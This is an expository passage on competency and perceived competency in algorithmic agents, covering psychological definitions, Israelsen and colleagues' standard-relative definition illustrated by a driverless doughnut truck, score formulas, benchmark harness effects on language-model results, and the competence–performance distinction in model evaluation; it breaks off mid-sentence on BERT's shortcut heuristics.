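# Competency and perceived competency in algorithmic agents

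## Human competency and the algorithmic agent

Competency is the ability to do a kind of task to a required standard. Psychologists, teachers and employers have long used the word for people. Engineers now also use it for algorithmic agents, which are programs that choose actions, such as the route planner in a driverless truck or a chatbot that answers customers. People who rely on an agent have some belief about how competent it is, called its perceived competency. They may give the agent work it does badly if they overestimate its competency, or leave a capable agent unused if they underestimate it.

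Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, trace such errors to two sources. First, people judge one another's abilities quickly from a little behaviour, but this habit is unreliable with machines whose successes and failures look nothing like human ones. Second, the machines mostly cannot determine or report the limits of their own abilities. The remedy they propose starts from a definition of competency that explicitly borrows from psychology and business, so this section begins with human competency.

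### Competence in people

Clark Hull's theory, which explained behaviour by biological needs, was losing influence in American psychology when White (1959) proposed a different kind of motive in *Motivation reconsidered*. He defined competence as "the ability to interact effectively with the environment" (quoted in the online psychology text *Competence motivation*) and argued that people want it for its own sake. His example is learning to grasp objects, handle them and let them go (reproduced on the child-care site CYC-Net). The practice is directed and persistent, but it cannot serve hunger or any other primary drive until the skill is nearly perfect, so something else must motivate it. White thus used "competence" to mean both an achieved capacity and the motive to achieve it, but only the capacity matters for programs.

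*Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (McClelland, 1973) drew attention to the question of how to test for such a capacity. McClelland argued that aptitude tests predict school grades because the tests resemble schoolwork, and that neither tests nor grades predict much else. His evidence was uneven. He compared only sixteen people from one class of the late 1940s, eight straight-A students and eight who barely passed, and could not tell the two groups' lists of careers apart 15 to 18 years later. He also cited Thorndike and Hagen's 12,000 correlations between aptitude scores and later occupational success, of which no more were significant than would be expected by chance. However, Ghiselli's review of fifty years of research reported a correlation of 0.23 between general intelligence tests and proficiency at work. McClelland objected that Ghiselli had not said how he measured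 proficiency, and guessed that many of the figures were based on supervisors' opinions.

That guess matters because an opinion about a worker is a perceived competency. In Chicago, Baehr and colleagues had found that the black policemen whom superiors rated highly also scored high on a scale of deference, but they found no such link among white policemen. A test that agreed with those ratings would have partly reflected the superiors' preference for deference.

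His alternative was criterion sampling, which means testing people on samples of the activity itself. He would assess driving with a driving test, not a paper exercise in following directions. To select police officers, a tester would follow some around, list what they do and sample from the list. He worried that tests would become absurdly narrow, as one training project had listed more than fifty separate skills for a single woodworking apprenticeship. He therefore wanted to assess abilities that are useful across clusters of tasks, such as clear communication and patience. He offered these ideas as brainstorming, without hard evidence that they would work better.

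*A Reconsideration of Testing for Competence Rather Than for Intelligence* (Barrett and Depinet, 1991) criticises the article and identifies five claims in it, the last being that "competencies" would predict important behaviour better than traditional tests. Much better evidence on that claim now exists. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares how well different hiring tools predict job performance, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Structured interviews score 0.42, job knowledge tests 0.40, work samples 0.33 and tests of general mental ability 0.31. A later update lowers the figure for general mental ability to 0.23.

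An influential 1998 review put the correlation with job performance at 0.51 for general ability and 0.54 for work samples. Some estimates have since changed because of newer data, and others because a statistical correction had made the older figures too high. People already in a job vary less than applicants do, which weakens any correlation, and reviewers adjusted for this with factors taken from studies of applicants. However, about 80 per cent of the studies tested current employees who had not been hired on the basis of the test being studied, and for them the weakening was usually small. The revised figures support McClelland's view to the extent that measures close to the job tend to predict best. He was wrong if he meant that general tests predict nothing, and work samples were only slightly better than general ability before the update. Results also vary widely between settings,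 and a work sample is of little use for choosing people who will learn the job only after hiring.

The concept has a separate history in education. Industrial and military trainers wanted short courses closely tied to the task, and American teacher training adopted their methods. General schooling came to similar ideas through the old aim of preparing pupils for life. Vitello, Greatorex and Shaw (2021) proposed a single definition for both traditions in *What is competence?*, a report for the examinations body Cambridge University Press & Assessment. They define competence as the ability to combine knowledge, skills and "psychosocial factors" (beliefs, attitudes, values, motives), as the context demands, so as "to consistently perform successfully within a specified domain".

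The domain is the field, such as plumbing or mathematics, and the context is the particular setting and conditions in which someone performs. A competent person succeeds across the contexts of the domain, including unfamiliar ones, so it is not enough to repeat one success under identical conditions or to succeed by luck. McDermott and Daniels (2023), in *What is Skill?*, imagine a pianist who hits keys at random and happens to play the score; nobody would credit the pianist with skill. Because competent people perform consistently, knowing that someone is competent helps predict how they will perform. Vitello and colleagues treat a statement of competence as a claim about what someone will be able to do. The claim also needs to specify a level, since "competent at car driving" is a different claim from "competent at advanced car driving". Some schemes, such as a licence to practise, divide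 people into competent and not yet competent, while others grade them along a continuum.

These accounts all involve an ability, a domain and a standard, but with different emphasis. White specifies the ability and its surroundings, and implies the standard with the word "effectively". McClelland takes the standard from the job. The Cambridge definition explicitly includes all three, along with attitude, which does not apply well to software. On that view, a competent construction worker has the attitude of working safely and puts on the helmet without thinking. Israelsen and colleagues leave out attitudes and motives, and define an agent's competencies by the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of it.

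The vocabulary needs settling before going further. Vitello and colleagues follow the educationist Hyland in keeping "competence" for a person's broad quality, as in a competent driver, and "competency" for a narrow element, such as completing one manoeuvre. The engineers use "competency" for both. From here on "competency" has their broad sense, the degree to which an agent meets a stated standard in stated contexts, and the plural "competencies" means particular abilities. (Noam Chomsky's "competence", a speaker's knowledge of a language as opposed to its use, is a separate technical term.)

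### The agent as a decision problem

Israelsen and colleagues develop their ideas through a deliberately simple example. A driverless truck carries doughnuts across a road network to a customer. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the load if it intercepts the truck. The gang's position is unknown, but the software can estimate it from the readings of unattended ground sensors. A human dispatcher supervises the truck. The dispatcher doesn't know the software in detail or control the driving, but can approve or cancel the run before departure.

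The agent in this story is the set of algorithms, models and data on board the truck. The truck's wheels, processor and sensors belong to the context, as do the roads. At each step the agent selects one of five actions: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. Some routes take longer but would let the sensors locate the gang first, while others are quick but leave the gang's position uncertain.

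A Markov decision process describes such a problem mathematically. The states, S, are the situations that can arise, here every pairing of a truck position with a gang position. The actions, A, are the five moves. The transition model, T, gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A truck that turns left will almost certainly be on the left-hand road a step later, while the gang may have gone any of several ways. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. The reward, R, assigns a number to each step. In the example, Israelsen and colleagues use values they call arbitrary: −100 for a step on the road, −1,000 for a step in the same place as the gang, and +1,000 for reaching the goal uncaught.

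A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value from a state s is the expected total of the rewards to come:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the 1,000 points for a delivery ten steps away are worth about 349 now. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value.

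The rewards affect how much risk an optimal policy takes. Suppose that a short route takes four steps and a long one eight, that the gang is only on the short route, and that γ is so near 1 that discounting hardly matters. The long route brings seven steps at −100 and then 1,000, for a total of 300. The short route brings 700 if the truck avoids the gang, and −1,200 if the gang catches it on the third step, ending the run. If the probability of capture is p, the short route is worth 700 − 1,900p on average, which is more than 300 when p is below about 0.21. Doubling the penalty for capture lowers this threshold to about 0.14. A policy can therefore be optimal for its rewards and still have a one-in-five chance of losing the doughnuts, which a dispatcher might find absurd.

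The algorithm that takes in S, A, T, R and γ and returns a policy is the solver. The best-known one, value iteration, starts from a guess at the value of every state and then improves the guesses round by round:

V(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In words, the new value of a state is the highest value that any single action offers, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of the states the action may lead to. The rounds provably converge on the optimum, but each round has to visit every state and action. A network with 100 positions has 10,000 states with one truck and one gang, and a million with a second gang. Engineers therefore use approximate solvers for large problems. Monte Carlo tree search, which Israelsen and colleagues use as an illustration, searches only the states reachable from the current one. The truck then follows an approximation of the optimal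 policy, which improves with more running time and computing power.

Reinforcement learning and much of robotics rely on the same components. Israelsen and colleagues expect their approach to extend to agents of other designs that supply equivalent components, and they think this requirement is not hard to meet. It may be harder for a chatbot, which can answer without an explicit transition model or reward.

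### Bounded rationality and design assumptions

Agents other than trucks also rely on approximation. Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" for reasoning with limited information and limited computing power. He compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, whose blades are the structure of the task and the abilities of whoever performs it. Israelsen and colleagues apply the idea to both the agent and its designers. The agent has finite computing power, partial information and limited means of acting. Its designers cannot foresee every condition, so they concentrate on those that seem important and tractable. Every agent therefore rests on design assumptions, which enter through the choice of state variables, the settings of the solver or, for an agent that learns, the selection of training data.

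In the delivery problem, the designers accounted for the gang. The state includes its position, the transition model includes its habits, and meeting it carries a penalty. The policy therefore already includes a response for when the gang appears somewhere the model gives it a fair chance of being.

They may well not have allowed for the effect of freak weather on the ground sensors. Suppose heavy rain stops the sensor from sending a signal at a junction where the gang is waiting. If the software takes the missing signal to mean that the gang isn't there, it places the gang somewhere else in its state and selects the best action for that state. The truck then drives into the gang, even though the solver and policy work as built. The software doesn't detect the fault because none of its variables represents the condition of the sensors.

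The choice of mathematical model can hide an assumption about sensors. If reliable sensors cover the whole network, the agent observes the gang's position at each step, and an ordinary Markov decision process is enough. Otherwise, the agent needs a probability for each place where the gang might be, which makes the problem a "mixed observability" process. If the truck's own position is also uncertain, the process is partially observable. Israelsen and colleagues use the ordinary version for simplicity. A designer who did the same for a real truck would be assuming, perhaps without stating it, that reliable sensors cover the whole network.

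They argue that the agent will probably perform as competently as its designers intended to the extent that assumptions hold, and that if any assumption fails, this becomes less likely, often drastically so. Their own example shows that only failures that bear on the task at hand matter. A truck built to deliver doughnuts could deliver bread or medical supplies just as well, because the cargo does not change the difficulty of the task. A late instruction to save fuel, avoid potholes or keep strictly to the speed limit would change the difficulty if the designers had not provided for it. A road network too large for the onboard processor would also change it, even with every sensor working. No designer can rule out all such failures for every setting, so the dispatcher's decision depends on how likely one is on this run and how much competency the agent would lose.

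## A definition relative to agent, context and standard

How much competency a truck loses in heavy rain depends on what the truck has to achieve. Israelsen and colleagues include this dependence in their definition, which ties the skills and behaviours expected by an evaluator to some desired standard. Read literally, the definition makes a competency one of the evaluator's requirements. The agent's overall competency is then the extent to which it meets those requirements. Simply calling an agent competent leaves out who set the requirements and where the agent will be working.

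### The parts of the definition

The agent includes the algorithms, models and data on board, and any approximations they rely on. Software that searches three moves ahead and software that searches ten are different agents, even in identical trucks. The context is everything else that affects the task. It includes the hardware, the roads, the starting positions of the truck and the gang, and changing conditions that the agent does not represent, such as traffic, humidity or processor temperature. An operator can install one agent in a whole fleet, or adapt it for a drone, and its competency may differ in each vehicle.

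Outcomes are results that someone cares about. For the doughnut run, they might be the delivery time, the number of times the gang intercepts the truck, the number of damaged doughnuts or how courteously the truck drives. The evaluator is whoever judges the agent, who could be the dispatcher, the bakery's owner, an engineer, a city official, a monitoring program or the agent itself. The standard is the benchmark or set of benchmarks the evaluator applies, such as an expected delivery time, a rate of successful deliveries or a maximum number of police tickets.

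A competency indicator is a function that compares outcomes with the standard and returns a score. Israelsen and colleagues write it as I(· | C, A, Σ), where C is the context, A the agent and Σ the standard, and the dot stands for the outcomes and states being compared. The bar means "given", as in a conditional probability, so the score can change if any of the three changes. Suppose the truck delivers 95 per cent of its loads within the hour but collects two police tickets a week. The same record meets the bakery owner's standard of 90 per cent on time but fails a city standard of at most one ticket a month.

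Statements of competency can be broad or narrow. A broad one might be that the truck can safely carry heavy loads through the city in hot, humid weather. A narrow one might be that, with a specified software configuration and road network, the truck can avoid the gang over 80 kilometres while carrying 200 kilograms of doughnuts at no more than 50 kilometres an hour, with its sensors between 0 and 30°C. Broad statements average over contexts, which can hide poor performance in one of them. If the truck succeeds on 99 per cent of dry days and 40 per cent of wet days, and one day in ten is wet, its overall success rate is 93 per cent, which is little help to a dispatcher deciding whether to send it out in the rain.

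Israelsen and colleagues use "competency assessment" in their introduction for the process of judging an agent. In their formal definitions, they use it for the degree to which the agent can achieve what the standard requires, and they call the process "competency evaluation". From here on, "assessment" means the process and "competency" means the degree. An assessment can take place before, during or after a task. The dispatcher might make one before the truck leaves, another on hearing that a road has closed, and another after the run to decide whether the software needs an upgrade.

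### What an agent achieves and how it does so

A standard can concern what the agent achieves, such as whether the truck reaches the customer on time and uncaught, or how the agent acts, such as whether the truck makes the best use of its information, for instance by trying to evade the gang. It can also concern both. Israelsen and colleagues argue that evaluators need to consider the two together, whereas earlier work had mostly dealt with one or the other.

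Their simulations show why. On a road network with several escape routes, an optimal policy gave the truck good prospects. When the solver had not finished computing the policy, every simulated run on that network ended with a negative total reward. On a second network, where the truck could not reach the goal without being captured, even the optimal policy failed. Judged by results alone, these two failures look the same, and the dispatcher should cancel both runs. An engineer could fix the unfinished policy with more computing time, but no policy would get the truck past the gang on the second network.

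Israelsen and colleagues distinguish what an agent achieves from how it achieves it, but they count some of the visible manner of driving, such as keeping four junctions between the truck and the gang, as part of the "what". "How" then refers mainly to whether the components that produce the behaviour, such as the agent's solver and its model of the world, are good enough, which is the subject of four further self-assessment indicators. Yet they also give evasive manoeuvres as an example of "how", and they admit that the two categories can overlap. The label matters little if the evaluator specifies whether a standard concerns results, manner of driving or the reasoning behind it.

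### Scoring outcomes against a standard

To turn outcomes into a score, Israelsen and colleagues borrow a measure from financial analysts, who use it to rate investments. Let z be a number that describes the outcome, with higher numbers better, and let z* be the lowest acceptable value. The agent, or the evaluator, simulates the policy many times and records z for each run. The upper partial moment, U, is the average gain above the standard, counting zero for every run that falls short. The lower partial moment, L, is the average shortfall, counting zero for every run that meets the standard. The score is

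score = (U − L) / (U + L)

It is 1 when no run falls short, −1 when no run exceeds the standard, and 0 when gains and shortfalls balance. (The published formula has a further parameter that makes the score change more or less steeply around 0. Its value here is 1.)

Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of landing 10 points above the standard and a 20 per cent chance of landing 30 points below it. U is 0.8 × 10 = 8, L is 0.2 × 30 = 6, and the score is 2/14, or 0.14. If the evaluator raises the standard by 5 points, the same outcomes lie 5 points above it and 35 below. U falls to 4, L rises to 7, and the score drops to −0.27, although the agent has not changed. The table gives the results for some other standards.

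| Change in the standard | Average gain (U) | Average shortfall (L) | Score | Chance of meeting the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 32 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| −5 | 12 | 5 | 0.41 | 80% |
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 0.14 | 80% |
| +5 | 4 | 7 | −0.27 | 80% |
| +9 | 0.8 | 7.8 | −0.81 | 80% |

The average reward alone would hide most of this. In the example, the average outcome is 2 points above the original standard. An agent that finishes exactly 2 points above that standard on every run has the same average, but it scores 1 because it never falls short. The value V that the solver maximises is also an average, though it discounts later rewards, so it cannot distinguish a steady agent from one that fails badly on a fifth of its runs.

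Rewards also have no natural scale. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes V ten times as large, so V means little to anyone who does not know how the designers set the rewards. Designers often just adjust the rewards until the agent behaves acceptably. Israelsen and colleagues therefore distinguish the agent's built-in utility from a "meta-utility", which expresses the evaluator's preferences about the gap between actual and desired outcomes. The agent does not use the meta-utility to choose its actions.

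However, the average alone decides whether their score is positive or negative, and the spread only affects how far it is from zero. This is because U − L is the average outcome minus the standard, while U + L is the average distance from the standard in either direction. In the last row of the table, the agent exceeds the standard four times out of five but scores −0.81 because its occasional failures are so large. For tasks that either succeed or fail, Israelsen and colleagues instead recommend the odds of success (the Omega ratio), which are 4 to 1 in every row of the table except the top one.

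Very different agents can also receive the same score. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of landing 800 above the standard and a 99 per cent chance of landing about 6 below it again gets 8 and 6, and so a score of 0.14. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest variants, such as one that gives extra weight to large margins.

They also say that a policy with a higher built-in value should ideally score higher, which this formula does not ensure. For example, an agent with an even chance of landing 26 above the standard or 20 below it averages 3 above, but scores only 0.13. An agent that always lands 2 above scores 1, despite its lower average. A small bakery might welcome a score that penalises risk, while a firm with thousands of trucks could absorb the losses and would probably prefer the higher average.

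### Luck, impossible tasks and lowered standards

Suppose a badly planned route takes the truck straight towards the gang, but the gang's motorcycles break down and the doughnuts arrive on time. If the evaluator scores only that run, L is 0 and the score is a perfect 1. To avoid this, the evaluator has to consider the whole range of possible outcomes. If the truck gets through only when the motorcycles break down, which happens on one run in fifty, the policy delivers one load in fifty. A standard for how the agent plans would expose the fault even on the lucky run.

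The evaluator must also be careful about what the description of the context includes. If it includes the breakdown, the truck is perfectly competent in that context. If it includes everything that happens on the run, down to each turn the gang takes, the outcome is almost fully determined, and being competent is no different from succeeding. The evaluator should therefore include only what someone could know beforehand, such as the road network and the weather forecast, and treat the rest as chance.

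Another difficulty arises when an excellent planner has a nearly impossible task. With the rewards given earlier, a standard of z* = 0 means the truck has to reach the customer within ten steps without meeting the gang. Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of an optimal policy on one typical network. The gang caught the truck in slightly more than half of them, and the score was negative. It seems harsh to call that agent incompetent, since nobody would call a surgeon incompetent for losing a patient no one could have saved.

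The verdict no longer seems harsh once we state its standard. The agent fails to break even on that network, but it plans as well as any agent could with the same model and rewards. The dispatcher needs to know that it will probably not break even. An engineer choosing between planners would do better to compare each one with the best achievable result, which allows for a difficult road, as we do when judging the surgeon.

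Lowering the standard can also make an agent "competent". In the table, a reduction of 30 brings the standard down to the agent's worst result, and the score rises to 1. This score is correct under the definition because the agent meets the new standard, but people may hear the score without the standard. A manufacturer that advertised the higher score without mentioning the reduction would be implying that the agent had improved. Publishing scores for a range of standards, which Israelsen and colleagues call a confidence profile, helps prevent this, though a buyer still has to work out which standard is strict enough for the job.

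### Is a relative competency subjective?

The verdict on an agent's competency depends on the standard, which evaluators choose, but whether the agent meets a given standard is a matter of fact. Similarly, a bridge may be strong enough for cars and too weak for 40-tonne lorries. People can argue about which traffic it ought to carry, but their wishes do not affect whether it will hold a lorry. Nor do anyone's beliefs affect whether an agent would deliver 90 per cent of its loads within the hour, on this network and in ordinary weather. An evaluator may estimate that rate wrongly, so that perceived competency differs from actual competency, which would be impossible if competency were only the evaluator's opinion.

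The objection is stronger where the standard is vague. Two people could watch the same drive and disagree about whether it was courteous. Counting complaints would narrow the disagreement, although the count would partly reflect how readily people in that city complain. The definition, read literally, also counts anything an evaluator expects as a competency, even if the expectation is foolish. It would still be a fact that the agent lacked such a competency, but the fact would not be worth knowing.

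### Rival definitions

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, define a system's competence in a situation as the best level of autonomy for it, given the human help available. In their running example, a self-driving car behind a parked truck can overtake only by using the oncoming lane, where it cannot see whether anything is coming. The car can wait, edge out for a better view, or go. It can do each at one of four levels of autonomy: the human drives, the car asks for approval first, the car acts while the human supervises, or the car acts unsupervised. Each combination of action and level has an expected cost, which includes the cost of reaching the goal, the cost of operating at that level and the cost to the human. The car's competence for an action is the level with the lowest expected cost, assuming the car knows exactly how the human tends to respond.

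This addresses the practical question of how much to delegate. Basich and colleagues favour it partly because it needs no arbitrary threshold between competent and incompetent. However, someone has to decide how to weight the different drawbacks, such as how many minutes of delay are worth a minute of the driver's attention, and that decision can be just as arbitrary as a threshold.

The definition also applies to the car and the human together, and Basich and colleagues accept that this system is only as competent as the human believes it to be. If a distrustful driver keeps taking over, a lower level of autonomy may work better even if the car drives perfectly. The effect could be considerable, because drivers differ. When two safety drivers supervised a prototype, their decisions to intervene were correlated with different features of the situation. Drivers may also respond to things unrelated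 to the car's ability. For example, a queue of traffic behind them could make them take over from a car that is waiting safely, which would lower the car's competence under this definition even though it drives as well as before. To judge the car itself, it is better to treat the driver as part of the context and to use Basich and colleagues' measure only for choosing the level of autonomy.

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence far more generally, as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The forum post *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* argues that this definition describes general competence instead. Most agents would achieve fewer goals after losing their legs, but it would be odd to call them less intelligent. Similarly, a company that outperforms an individual is not necessarily more intelligent, because it has different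 ways of acting on the world.

As a definition of competency, the phrase lacks a standard and does not specify which environments matter. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, can only play Go, so it achieves goals in hardly any environments, yet it is highly competent at Go by the standard of human professionals. Conversely, an agent that drives well in a thousand cities may fail in the one where the bakery is. Combining performance across many environments into one number requires deciding how much each environment counts, and that decision can affect the verdict as much as the choice of standard.

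*A Case for Competent AI Systems* (Karlapalem, 2023) distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from competency, what it does successfully. Its example is a 1966 court case about James Liebman, who walked through the closed glass door of his motel room at night while looking at a business associate inside. He was capable of avoiding doors but did not avoid this one.

Israelsen and colleagues could describe the accident as a failure in a difficult context, but Karlapalem also counts hardware as part of the AI system. If the truck's processor overheats and the search does not finish in time, Karlapalem would say the system has become less competent, while Israelsen and colleagues would say the agent is the same and its context has got worse. The delivery is late on either account. Separating the agent from its context helps the bakery see what to replace, because the same agent will plan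 as well as before in a truck with a better fan.

### Where a language-model agent ends

Software is easy to tell from hardware in a truck, but a language-model agent is nearly all software, so evaluators have to decide which software belongs to the agent. The model takes in and produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, presents the task, passes on the model's actions and controls how much of the earlier exchange the model receives at each step.

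The choice of harness can change a score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals players have to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives September 2026 results for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the "Standard" harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it has selected. It scored 99.9 per cent with the "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

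These are each harness's best results, and they come from different reasoning-effort settings. At equal settings, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, far above its best result on the Standard harness.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest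 in the higher figure, since it sells the interface it recommends for such tests, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also show a large effect.

The definition by Israelsen and colleagues gives good reason to count the harness as part of the agent. If a truck's software erased its estimate of the gang's position after every junction, we would blame the software for the truck's poor decisions, not the road. By this reasoning, ARC Prize tested two agents that share a model, and one is much more competent at these games than the other.

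ARC Prize, however, had a good reason to treat the harness as part of the context. It wanted to compare models from different companies, so it tested them all through the same minimal interface. On this view, Astra is one agent with a competency of 62.7 per cent in one context and 99.9 per cent in another. Neither score is a mistake, and ARC Prize now publishes both, with the harness labelled.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that an evaluator should declare the "candidate boundary", meaning which components are under test, and whether the conditions outside it stay fixed or vary. They liken a model to a racing engine and a complete agent to a Formula 1 car. Engineers can test engines on a bench under equal loads, but a faster lap may be due to the tyres, the driver or the strategy. Suppose two models score 62 and 58. If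 they used the same harness, the difference supports a claim about the models under that harness, but if each used a harness that its developers tuned for it, the scores support a claim only about the complete systems. Any other undeclared difference may be the cause of the gap.

News coverage of Astra often overlooked the boundary. Many reports compared its 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW. TNW admits that its own launch story did the same. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent. That is still a very large improvement, and a reader can attribute it to the model with more confidence.

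Anyone deciding whether to delegate work has to judge the complete system, because that is what will do the work. A company that uses OpenAI's interface with the same settings can learn more from the Provider Adapter results, at least for tasks that resemble these games. A company that builds its own harness would have to run its own tests, because neither figure applies to its system.

Even a declared boundary can change during a task. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that allowed it to write and execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. By the end of the game, these programs helped choose its moves, so they were part of the agent under the definition used here. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together. It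 also warns that the conditions differ from those of its human tests, in which people had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

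## Skills, behaviours and what one shows about the other

The definition by Israelsen and colleagues covers both skills and behaviours. The evaluator can watch behaviour, such as the doughnut truck stopping short of a junction, waiting until its sensors locate the gang, and taking the other road. A skill is a general capability that carries over from one task to others, such as evading pursuers, and the evaluator has to infer it from behaviour. The gang will be somewhere else on the next run, so this escape only helps the dispatcher if it came from a skill the truck can use again.

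The inference can fail in two ways. The truck may have escaped without any skill at evasion, because its software turns left at every junction. Or it may have the skill but get caught because rain has disabled a sensor.

Writers on AI disagree about what "skill" means. François Chollet, who designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles, uses it for performance on a particular task and treats generality separately, so in his sense a program that plays only chess can be highly skilled. Most of the authors below use "capability", "ability" or "competence" for roughly what "skill" means here.

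### Competence and performance

The distinction between what a mind knows and what it manages to do comes from Noam Chomsky's work in linguistics. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies it to machines. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, while performance is how the system behaves when it has to use that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim". A listener who gets lost in "The doughnut the driver the bakery hired dropped rolled away" knows how English clauses nest but has run out of working memory. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge.

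A researcher can test whether an agent lacks a skill or just can't show it by removing the suspected obstacle and looking again. For example, babies drop their toys with no apparent regard for gravity. They may not understand it, or they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed infants puppet shows, which require no hand control. The infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, which showed that they already knew about gravity.

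Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. He learnt some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language itself.

Firestone argues that people who compare humans with machines rarely take this step. An image classifier that labels an overturned school bus a snowplough seems to see nothing like we do, but it often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can answer more freely. People also see sharply and in colour only near the centre of their gaze, while the classifier may receive an image that is equally sharp throughout. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine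 limits, or adapting the task to each. Differences that remain after these adjustments are more likely to be deep.

Competence in Chomsky's sense belongs to the system and stays with it as conditions change, so it is close to a skill. An agent's competency also depends on the context. A truck with a dead sensor keeps its skill at evasion but may have little competency on a particular road on a particular night. The dispatcher needs to know the truck's competency, while an engineer deciding whether to replace the sensor or rewrite the software needs to know its skill.

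### Failing despite the skill

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that AI researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence almost only to a language model's successes. Researchers readily ask whether a success reflects real competence, but they treat a failure as showing that the model lacks it. Millière and Rathkopf call this second habit "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks other possible causes of failure. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that models know things as people do.

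A test sometimes demands an ability besides the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, tested language models' grammar in two ways. In one, they showed the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was better English. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results. A model may therefore keep track of whether verbs agree with their subjects and still have trouble stating a judgement about it.

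A model may also have too little computation to show what it can do. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can refine its internal state many times before it answers. One test sentence, with a word missing, describes someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of refinement, the model favoured "jars" for the missing word, and after more rounds the same model favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

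Another process inside the model can also keep a skill from showing in its behaviour. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that was learning modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network had already formed a general method for such sums, but it still performed poorly on new ones because of answers it had memorised earlier. Its results improved when later training removed the memorised answers.

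Test conditions can distort comparisons between language models and people. Lakretz and colleagues found that humans beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. However, the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better.

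Someone determined to defend a model could blame every failure on an auxiliary factor. Millière and Rathkopf guard against this with two conditions: the factor must make performance worse, and it must be conceptually independent of the competence being tested. Experiments can settle whether the first condition is met, but the second can be contentious, as in a dispute over letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that the models lack a general competence at analogy.

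Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If a model with such a tool solves the puzzles, counting was the obstacle. Critics could still object that keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy, so the tool would supply part of the skill that the puzzle was meant to test. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of the order, but can look back at the printed alphabet. The disagreement is then about what the skill includes, which further test results cannot settle.

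The format of an answer can also hide a skill. GPT-4 once seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates, but work cited in Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* traced the drop to a superficial change in the layout of the model's code, which the test could not handle. More generally, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as a missing capability, because the cause may be ambiguous wording, an unstable run or a program that misread the answer.

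However, the formatting is a problem for a company that feeds the model's output straight into a compiler. The model can still program, but it does not meet the company's standard in that context. The company could solve this with a few lines of code that strip out the formatting, whereas it would need to replace a model that could not program.

### Succeeding without the skill

BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. McCoy and colleagues showed that three simple rules largely explained its scores. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises. This works for "The driver and the guard left", which implies that the guard left. It fails for "The driver who paid the guard left", which also contains the words "the guard left" but doesn't imply that the guard did so. When McCoy and colleagues wrote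 items on which the rules give the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped.

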